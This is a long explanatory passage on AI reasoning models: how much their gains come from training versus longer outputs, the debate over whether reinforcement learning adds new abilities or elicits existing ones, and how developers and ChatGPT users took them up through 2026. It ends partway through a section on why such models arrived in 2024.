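Suppose, as an invented example, that the curve gives a score of 50% at GPT-4o's level of computation, 75% at ten times as much and 90% at a hundred times as much. A reasoning model that scores 75% has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, and one that scores 90% has a gain of 100. The curve flattens near the top, so a few points there correspond to a very large difference in computation.

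Ho and Berg estimated the gain from GPT-4o to o1 at about 9 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. They also used the hardest problems in MATH and a practice version of the AIME, and compared several reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most estimates fell between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training computation than their counterparts. On these tests, the gain was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer.

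Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They drew each curve from only a few models, and some of the test problems may have been in the training data. They also had to guess which models belonged together. For Anthropic, they assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and any other improvement would inflate the estimate. The estimate could also be too low, because newer models in a family benefit from better pre-training methods as well as from more computation. Attributing all of this progress to computation makes the curve too steep, which understates how much more computation it would take to match the reasoning model's lead.

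The method didn't work for DeepSeek because there were too few models for a good curve and the finished DeepSeek-V3 had already learned from the outputs of an earlier version of R1. The largest gains are also partly hypothetical, because there may not be enough text in the world for pre-training on that scale.

### Better answers or longer answers?

A reasoning model can perform better by using the same number of tokens more effectively or by using more tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, so Ho and Berg compared the two settings. They found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so if the total gain is tenfold, each contributes a factor of about three.

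Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), pointed out a flaw in this comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much as 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off, so the share credited to training included some benefit from length. Using the same data, Ord fitted a line to the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, then used the line to estimate what that model would score if it wrote no more than the older one. The gain at equal length is that estimate minus the older model's actual score, and the rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

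| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

A straight line cannot be right near 100%, so the figure for the practice AIME is probably exaggerated. Ord reports that the gain at equal length is still much smaller with an S-shaped curve.

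The split matters because developers pay for training once but for tokens every time someone uses the model. On the MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, answering a million questions would cost $5,000 with 500-token answers and $150,000 with answers 30 times as long. DeepSeek's reasoning training cost $294,000, about as much as two million of the longer answers would at that price.

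The share of the improvement that Ord attributes to longer answers depends partly on the training. Ord credits reinforcement learning with teaching the model to use long chains productively, and ordinary models gain little from instructions to write at greater length. The analysis covers only one pair of models, at the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Ord leaves open what a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would do.

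Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that a model may use more tokens simply because it is doing a larger task. Suppose a person charges $100 for a one-hour task and $1,000 for a ten-hour one, while a model does them for $2 and $20. The model's cost rises tenfold but stays at 2% of the human price. If the model instead needs $50 to do the one-hour task reliably, it costs half the human price, and further gains of that kind will soon make it uneconomic. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, where the cost stays low relative to the human price, apart from some results such as those at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, its charts use made-up data, so they illustrate the comparison but provide no evidence of how costs actually changed.

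Some of the running cost may also disappear later, because developers can train new models on long, correct solutions, as DeepSeek did with its small models. In early 2025, Epoch AI noted that the ordinary version of xAI's Grok-3 did well on AIME problems, and took this as a sign that the model had learned from a reasoning model's outputs.

### One attempt or many?

The second dispute is about elicitation, or bringing out an ability a model already has. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among *k* samples. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

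In a hypothetical test of ten problems, a base model solves each of six problems on 30% of attempts and each of the other four on 5%. After reinforcement learning, it solves each of the first six on 90% of attempts but never solves the other four.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model is much better for a user who asks once, but the base model can solve more of the problems over many attempts if someone can recognise a correct answer among the wrong ones.

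*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions led when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

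The base models could solve almost every AIME problem that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues also checked, on only two problems, how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found that they resembled the ones the base model was already most likely to write. Distillation, by contrast, apparently did teach a model something new, because a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs beat its base model at every *k* they tested.

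A likely reason for the narrowing is that training often misses the base model's rare successes. If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains no correct one about 72% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can settle on a wrong approach before it has sampled the rare right one, and predicts that the losses will be mainly on such borderline problems.

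### What was already in the base model

The self-correction in R1-Zero's text also predates the reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's base model already wrote "wait", "Aha" and "verify the problem" in some of its answers to 500 MATH questions. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers with such passages were not necessarily more accurate. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) cites several other studies that found self-correction in base models. It also cites a report that self-verification emerged during reinforcement learning in a model with about a trillion parameters, but notes that the report omitted how often the base model had verified its own work.

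Training can improve a model's math accuracy even when the rewards don't depend on whether its answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random. Its accuracy on the 500-problem version of MATH rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so that gain must have come from something the model could already do. Researchers disagree about what it was. The original explanation is that GRPO's clipping rule strengthens habits that were already common, in this case reasoning in computer code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain to contamination. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the MATH problems, compared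 with 3.8% for a Llama model from Meta. The paper also notes that the prompt format can make the Qwen base model look worse than it is before training. A third explanation is that the effect depends on how strong the model is, since it also appeared outside the Qwen family.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the three explanations and finds that the question is still open. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME problems from 2025, and Llama and another open model, OLMo2, improved little or got worse. This combination of model and test is therefore poor evidence about what reinforcement learning teaches, and the result does not show that rewards are unimportant in general.

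### Better sampling without training

If training mainly makes good solutions more probable, a suitable way of sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) by raising the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power and rescaling, which makes the most probable solutions much more common.

Suppose a solution can start in two ways. The first leads to a single chain of thought, with probability 0.4, and the second leads to two different chains, with probability 0.3 each. A model normally chooses the second start 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to favour probable text, sharpens each choice separately and would raise that to 84%. Karan and Du's method instead raises the probability of each whole chain to a power, in this example the fourth. The first start then has a weight of 0.4⁴, or 0.0256,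 and the second has a weight of 2 × 0.3⁴, or 0.0162, so the method chooses the first start 61% of the time. It can therefore prefer a step that leads to one more probable solution over a step that leads to several less probable ones.

Nobody can list all possible chains, so the method uses an approximation. It picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable the two versions are. Repeating this many times takes almost nine times as many tokens as writing one answer.

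On the 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with the new method and 78.5% after GRPO. On the HumanEval programming problems, it scored 57.3% with the new method and 53.7% after GRPO training, which used only mathematics. These results support elicitation less strongly than they appear to. Lowering the temperature alone raised the MATH score to 69.0%, so about two thirds of GRPO's apparent gain came from comparing it with a base model on an unfavourable setting. The same model also improved with random rewards, and its solutions averaged fewer than 700 tokens, much shorter than the chains of o1 or R1.

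Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the test on harder problems. They tested a newer base model with 4 billion parameters on 120 AIME problems, allowing up to 8,192 tokens. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Karan and Du's method gave no consistent gain over always choosing the most probable token, and it raised the share of responses that never reached an answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

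Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the trained model's advantage. They generated text with the base model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but they raised accuracy to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90% of the full gain.

The first borrowed token was always "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, and changing nothing else, raised its score to 13.2%. Later borrowed tokens mattered more, and most were ordinary changes of wording. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the score to 4.5%, so words associated with self-correction help only when they come at the right moment.

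With many attempts, the mixture did better than the model from which it borrowed:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Mixture of the two | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The first two rows agree with Yue and colleagues, since the trained model's lead disappears by 256 attempts. The third row suggests that a model can make better choices without losing as much variety. However, the mixture's lead over the base model at 256 attempts could be chance, and the mixture has to run both models for every token.

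### The case for new abilities

Critics of the pass@k evidence point out that a correct answer does not always mean correct reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if another language model also judges its reasoning correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning kept an advantage over its base model, because the base model had often reached right answers through faulty reasoning.

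Yue and colleagues anticipated this problem and read some of the solutions themselves. They found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school problems it rarely solved, and to five of six hard AIME problems. Those samples are small, but the same crossover appeared in programming, where a program is much less likely to pass all its tests by luck. Lucky guesses probably account for some, but not all, of the base models' apparent reach in mathematics.

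Another reply is that most of these experiments stopped too early. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) argued that prolonged training can make a model solve problems that its base model fails even after extensive sampling. A related report from the chip company Nvidia, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes about 16,000 processor-hours of training on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The starting model had already learned from R1's outputs, so these gains came on top of existing reasoning training. But pass@1 cannot show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

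*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found some of both effects in another small model. After training, the model solved 29 school problems it had previously got wrong, but the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 more steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They concluded that short training mainly brings out existing ability and that longer training can add a modest amount of new ability.

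Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about what a base model already knows by training one from scratch on an artificial task. The model learned rules for replacing groups of letters with single letters, and applied them one at a time. It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens, and was rewarded only for getting the final letter right. On the harder strings, making one replacement at a time did not fit within the limit.

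During reinforcement learning, the model began to combine rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it can turn "bae" directly into "a". Its training data had not included examples of such shortcuts. On the two hardest groups of problems, the base model failed in all 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved problems with 16 attempts. A language model with 4 billion parameters showed a similar effect when simplifying logic circuits.

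This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a new procedure out of familiar steps, but weaker evidence that training lets a model solve entirely new problems. The strings were hard only because of the length limit, and the slow method would also have worked with more space.

If a model has no suitable method, reinforcement learning may have nothing to improve. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned to solve problems forwards, backwards or both ways. Reinforcement learning then taught the models that knew both methods to pick the right one. Models that knew only one method improved, then levelled off at about 60% or 50%.

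Training on a small number of solutions from a teacher may be enough to get a model past such a limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled each problem 256 times to find the ones at the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of those problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The teacher may have supplied the new ideas, as in distillation.

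On balance, the published experiments suggest that short training runs on small models mainly elicit abilities the base model already has. They provide much weaker evidence about the leading companies' models, which are larger and have had far more reinforcement learning. Elicitation can be very useful, because a base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right.

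### How far did the gains spread?

Sprague and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with mathematics and logic. Training models to reason helped on a wider range of tasks. When Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and ordinary models across its benchmark collection, only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. On most of the others, the reasoning models scored more than 5 points higher.

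Reasoning models showed little gain on a creative writing test or on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suggested that such tasks are harder to check and that developers had put less effort into them. But reasoning models did better on another test that uses images and on one that asks for creative, open-ended answers. Benchmarks exaggerate how widely the gains spread, because people tend to build them from questions with clear answers, where this kind of training works best.

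### The early predictions and the results by late 2026

In an early critique, *The Problem with Reasoners*, Aidan McLaughlin called o1 the most exciting kind of model since GPT-4 but thought it did badly on the problems people should care about. McLaughlin argued that reinforcement learning works for board games and protein folding, but not for open-ended thought without clear feedback. For example, a program could reward philosophy essays by predicting a teacher's grades, but a model trained that way would never surpass the teacher.

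Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, from early 2025, also predicted the largest gains on tasks that are easy to check, but treated those gains as more important. Its author gave a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI, given any mathematical statement and 30 days, would find a correct proof or disproof more often than any individual mathematician. The author expected reliable agents for ordinary computer work to come significantly later, and did not expect reasoning models to automate all of AI research within a few years.

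The prediction about mathematics has held up well. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and solved the last problem that every earlier model had failed.

AI has also produced new mathematics. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about points exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Terence Tao explained a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, that came from work with Anthropic's Fable. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI's AI refuted a central assumption about how hard some logic problems are in October,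 with a proof that a computer could check. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

These successes don't quite fulfill the essay's prediction, which concerned the success rate on arbitrary statements. People hear about the conjectures that AI resolves but not about all those it attempts. Still, with a year left, the prediction looks much more likely to come true than it did in 2025.

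Agents have advanced faster than the essay suggested. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This fits the essay's reasoning, since tests can check much of a programmer's work, but agents also do jobs that are harder to check. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's accounts. Being widely available does not make agents reliable, and AI has not replaced office workers across the economy. The essay's doubt about AI research is closer to being tested. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

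McLaughlin was right that clear feedback matters, but underestimated how many important problems provide it, including many in mathematics and software. The results are weaker evidence about philosophy or fiction, where it is still hard to tell whether a model has surpassed its teachers.

Reasoning training explains only part of these results. Since o1, developers have also improved their base models, given models tools, run many agents together and used more computation on each problem. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate covers only the first reasoning models on a few tests, and there is not enough public data to make a similar estimate for the systems that produced the 2026 proofs.

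Ward and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.5 has a three-minute time horizon without written reasoning, which gives a rough idea of how much today's models depend on writing out their reasoning. The gap between three minutes and a day's programming is very large, but it includes the benefits of tools and of writing any steps at all, as well as the training that taught models to use both.

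## How quickly did people and companies take up reasoning models?

Within six months of o1-preview's release in September 2024, five other companies had released reasoning models. During 2025, programmers moved much of their work to these models. Most ChatGPT users did not switch to them, even after OpenAI let them use one for free.

### How long rivals needed

The dates below come from the companies' own announcements:

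| Developer | First reasoning model open to the public | Date | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 2 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 2½ |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 3 |
| xAI | Grok 3, with a "Think" setting | February 2025 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5½ |
| Mistral | Magistral | 10 June 2025 | 9 |

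The first three were previews or experimental versions. DeepSeek offered its preview only in its own chat app. It released the finished R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. Meta moved more slowly, and the Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 did not include a reasoning model.

These intervals are shorter than the models' development times. DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1-preview came out, and other companies had also been working on reinforcement learning for language models. Since OpenAI disclosed little about its method, rivals mainly learned from o1 that the approach worked.

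### Prices and the stock market

o1-preview was expensive. Companies that build a model into their own software pay for each token through an interface called an API, and OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens, six times the price of GPT-4o's August 2024 version. Customers also paid that rate for the chain of thought, which they could not see. The last column below gives the output cost of an invented answer with 500 visible tokens, plus 5,000 tokens of reasoning for every model except GPT-4o.

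| Model | Price from | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Output cost of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | 0.5 cents |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | $15 | $60 | 33 cents |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 | 1.2 cents |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | $3 | $15 | 8.3 cents |
| o3, after an 80% price cut | June 2025 | $2 | $8 | 4.4 cents |
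| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2 | $10 | 5.5 cents |

In this example, o1-preview costs 66 times as much as GPT-4o because each token costs six times as much and it uses eleven times as many. The price per token has since come down. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol*, OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for that model, the same as GPT-4o cost in 2024. The remaining extra cost comes from the length of the answers.

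R1's low price and published weights alarmed investors. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The usual explanation was that developers would need far fewer Nvidia chips if they could train a strong model so cheaply. But R1 had already been out for a week, and DeepSeek had published the cost of training its base model in December. The new development that weekend was that DeepSeek's chat app had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

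The fall in the share price therefore measures attention more than use. Even the downloads don't show how many people used R1, because the app answered with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 unless the user pressed the "DeepThink" button. The investors' argument also left out the chips needed to run a model, and reasoning models need more chips for each answer.

Four days later, OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, and let free ChatGPT users try it by pressing the "Reason" button. Until then, only paying users had access to reasoning models in ChatGPT, and at launch OpenAI had limited them to 30 messages a week with o1-preview. Lack of access therefore no longer explains why so few people used reasoning models from the end of January 2025, though free users still had usage limits.

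### From a separate model to a setting

At first, customers had to choose between an ordinary model and a reasoning model. Anthropic combined the two in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and let developers limit the number of tokens it used for extended thinking. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, a program that analyzed each question and sent it to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model.

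The distinction then blurred further. In November 2025, TestingCatalog's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 to all ChatGPT users* described a new version of the fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, that automatically determined when to reason for longer. By October 2026, four positions on a slider in ChatGPT, from "Instant" to "Extra High", all used a single model, GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. TrustList notes that developers who use GPT-6.2 Sol through the API can no longer turn reasoning off completely.

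Uptake has become harder to measure. In early 2025, a request to a reasoning model almost always produced a long chain of thought, and somebody had chosen to use it. A request to a newer model may involve very little reasoning, and the user may not know about it.

### Over half the tokens on OpenRouter

The largest public study of use is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). The team work at OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 300 models through one interface, and at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They analysed records of billions of requests, containing over 100 trillion tokens in total. The records include the model, the time and the number of tokens, but not the text.

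The researchers calculated the weekly share of all tokens that went through reasoning models. It rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to more than 50% by November. This does not mean that half of all tokens were reasoning, because the count includes input as well as output.

Input makes up most of the tokens. By late 2025, an average request had over 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, so about 94% of the tokens were text that users or their software had sent. A long request therefore adds much more to a model's share of tokens than a short one. For example, if nine people each ask an ordinary model a question that takes 500 tokens, including the answer, and a programmer sends 20,000 tokens of code to a reasoning model, the reasoning model would handle 10% of the requests and 82% of the tokens.

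Requests about code often exceeded 20,000 input tokens, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% by the end of the period. The starting figure is less certain because OpenRouter only began to label topics consistently in May, using a sample of about 0.25% of requests. Some of the growth in reasoning models could reflect this growth in programming. The average output was 400 tokens, including any reasoning, so either reasoning models handled a minority of requests or many of their chains of reasoning were short.

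New releases pushed the share up too. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 all came out in the second half of 2025, and a developer who wanted the latest model got one that could reason. The researchers counted tokens by model, so tokens from a model with optional reasoning may count even when the developer had switched reasoning off. Promotions also distort the figures. The company xAI gave away one of its models through some consumer apps for a time. The researchers excluded free launch traffic from their ranking of reasoning models, in which xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 came first, but did not say whether they also excluded it from the overall share.

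OpenRouter's customers are better placed than most to adopt new models quickly. They have chosen a service built for switching between models, and often need to change only a model's name in their code to try a new one. New open models could win a substantial share of the traffic within weeks. The data leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google, people who run models on their own computers, and everyone who uses a chatbot's own app. More than half of the tokens that went to open models were for role-play and storytelling, so some of the traffic comes from consumers who use another company's app, not just from programmers.

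Even with these reservations, the change is too large to be only an artefact of the counting. Developers could use ordinary models throughout the year, often at lower prices, but by the end of the year reasoning models handled more than half of the tokens.

### 320 times as many reasoning tokens

OpenAI reported in *The state of enterprise AI* (December 2025) that the average organisation using its API consumed about 320 times as many reasoning tokens as a year earlier. This figure counts only chain-of-thought tokens, and only those used by business customers who built OpenAI's models into their own products and systems.

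The multiple is so large partly because usage started from almost nothing. A year earlier, the only reasoning models in OpenAI's API were o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, and the company had at first restricted both to customers who had already spent at least $1,000. OpenAI did not publish the starting amount, so the multiple can't be converted into a number of tokens.

Longer chains also raise the figure, even if the number of tasks stays the same. If an organisation sends 40 times as many requests to reasoning models and the average chain becomes eight times as long, it uses 320 times as many reasoning tokens. OpenAI did not say how much of the growth came from more requests and how much from longer chains. GPT-5 also reasoned by default in the API, so a company that replaced GPT-4o with it and changed nothing else began to use reasoning tokens.

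An average can also hide large differences between customers. Over 9,000 organisations had processed more than 10 billion tokens of all kinds, and nearly 200 of them had processed more than a trillion. A few very heavy users could account for much of the increase.

The same report has more informative figures about people. Among employees who used ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, at least once a month, 14% had never used reasoning. Among daily users, the figure was only 1%. However, someone who tried reasoning once counts the same in these figures as someone who relies on it.

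### The consumer record

For the general public, the best figures come from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a post of August 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes. They give the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day, before and after the release of GPT-5:

| ChatGPT users | Before GPT-5 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus ($20 a month) | 7% | 24% |

At the time covered by the "before" column, o1-preview had been out for almost 11 months, and free users had had access to a reasoning model for six. Plus subscribers were paying for a choice of models, but only 7% of them used a reasoning model on a typical day. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, took the figures to show how few people had ever used the menu to switch from GPT-4o to a stronger model.

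Altman gave the new figures by 10 August, three days after GPT-5 came out. People's needs can't have changed that quickly, so most of the increase must have come from changes to the product, above all the router, and perhaps curiosity about a new release. The figures therefore reflect the effect of a default more than demand for reasoning. The percentages are small, but 7% of every 100 million daily free users is 7 million people.

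The router lasted four months for free users. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching for them and for subscribers to Go, a plan that costs about $5 a month. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the company's notice describing the change as a way "to maximize choice". Both groups then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

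The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives two further explanations for the rollback, both from a report by the magazine WIRED. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat. A person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a hard question. OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button that cuts the thinking short. Reasoning also costs more to run, and free users don't pay for it.

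This evidence for impatience is limited. The claim about daily users comes from one anonymous source and came without figures. OpenAI also had a financial reason to want the change, whatever its users preferred. But it had a strong interest in keeping people on ChatGPT, so it would probably have been slower to remove a feature that attracted them.

### What users get in late 2026

OpenAI has not brought back the router for free users. In August 2026, it made GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, their default and promised them unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. The button makes Luna think for longer but does not switch to a stronger model. The Decoder therefore complained in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's best reasoning models. OpenAI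 replied that Luna was still better than the previous free default.

In October, free and Go users moved to GPT-6 Luna and paying users to GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026), although another OpenAI help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for free users that month. Plus subscribers can set the slider to "Medium" or "High", and more expensive plans have higher levels. GPT-6.2 followed on 23 November for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, but not for free or Go users (Schock, *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT*, 2026).

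OpenAI has also made automatic reasoning less prominent for paying customers. In March 2026, it moved automatic switching between "Instant" and "Thinking" into a settings menu. By October, the equivalent setting was available to Business customers but no longer to Plus and Pro users on the web, who had to choose a level themselves. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6, it kept each user's existing level, so "Instant" users stayed on "Instant".

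Altman's figures from August 2025 still appear to be the most recent for daily use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), published in June, covers the free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but doesn't give the share of people who use reasoning. It does report that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. More varied use could lead people to harder questions, but that is only a guess. The share of free users who use reasoning has quite possibly fallen since they lost the router.

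A low share would also mean less than it did in 2025, because the fast models may do some reasoning of their own and developers can train them on the outputs of reasoning models. Free users get Luna without pressing a button, and in OpenAI's internal test with questions on finance, medicine and law, it gave 62% fewer answers containing a factual error than the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Why developers and consumers differed

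Reasoning does little to improve answers to most chatbot questions. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced even quicker replies for common questions, such as which football team has won the most Super Bowls. A model can answer this from its training or by looking it up. Reasoning helps most with problems that have many dependent steps, such as repairing a large program. A programmer can also usually run the repaired program to see whether it was worth the longer wait.

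Waiting is also more of a problem in a conversation, where the user has nothing to do until the answer arrives, than for a programmer, who can leave a coding agent to work and come back later. Some businesses need fast answers too. OpenAI describes how the software company Intercom built a system that answers customer-service calls. Even a short pause can make callers hang up, so several minutes of reasoning would be useless however good the answer. Intercom chose a model built for fast speech and has since cut the delay by 48%.

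Developers pay OpenAI for every token, so the model's reasoning brings in revenue when they use it. Free users pay nothing and subscribers usually pay a fixed fee, so reasoning for them adds to OpenAI's costs. This gives the company a reason to make reasoning the default for developers and an option for everyone else. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price went with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The comparison doesn't show what happens when one model's price changes, but it suggests that many developers will pay more for better results, since a few dollars is little compared with the cost of an hour of a programmer's time.

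Defaults widen these differences. A developer chooses a model once and the software uses it for every later request, while a free ChatGPT user has to know that reasoning exists, recognise a question that needs it, and select it. The Decoder argues that most people don't know ChatGPT has different models. If so, the share before GPT-5 was under 1% both because many users didn't know they had a choice and because others didn't want to wait. That makes it weak evidence of how many people would choose to wait if they saw both answers side by side.

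Some of these obstacles are getting smaller. GPT-6 can start to answer while it is still thinking and add to the answer later. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, agents that work on a user's tasks between conversations. At launch, they ran on GPT-6 Astra, the model then behind ChatGPT's "Pro" reasoning level. A person who gives a Dot a task uses a reasoning model without choosing one or watching it think.

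### Use and economic effect

A company can make reasoning available in a day, and its customers can start using it within months, but there is much weaker evidence of how much more work they get done. In an OpenAI survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 organisations that use its products, 75% said that AI had improved the speed or quality of their work. ChatGPT Enterprise users estimated that it saved them 40 to 60 minutes on each day they used it.

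These are workers' own estimates, collected by a company that sells the product, and they cover AI as a whole. Even if they are accurate, they don't show how much of the time ordinary models would have saved. The report links larger savings to the use of advanced features, including GPT-5's "Thinking" mode. Workers who reported saving more than 10 hours a week used eight times as many credits, OpenAI's unit for paid use, as those who reported saving none. But they also used more models and more tools for a wider range of tasks, and people whose work suits AI have more reason to do all of this. To isolate the effect of reasoning, a study would have to give similar workers the same tools, with reasoning switched on for only some of them, and measure their output.

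## Why did it take until 2024?

In hindsight, the method behind o1 and R1 looks obvious. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on human ratings to build ChatGPT, and "Let's think step by step" was widely known. People who followed the field discussed combining the two in 2022 and 2023. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the ideas behind training on verifiable rewards were not new either. After o1 appeared, some observers asked why nobody had trained such a model on a large scale in 2022 or early 2023. If OpenAI was too busy, Google DeepMind or a well-funded start-up could have done it.

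There are several possible answers, and more than one can be true. The base models may have been too weak, or the idea may have been harder to get working than it looks. The training may have cost too much, companies may have been busy with chat products, or the work may have been going on in secret.

### Were the base models too weak?

Reinforcement learning on final answers needs a model that already succeeds now and then. DeepSeek had R1-Zero write 16 attempts at each question. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, the chance that a group of 16 contains a success is

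1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

If it solves the problem once in 10 tries, the chance is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%.

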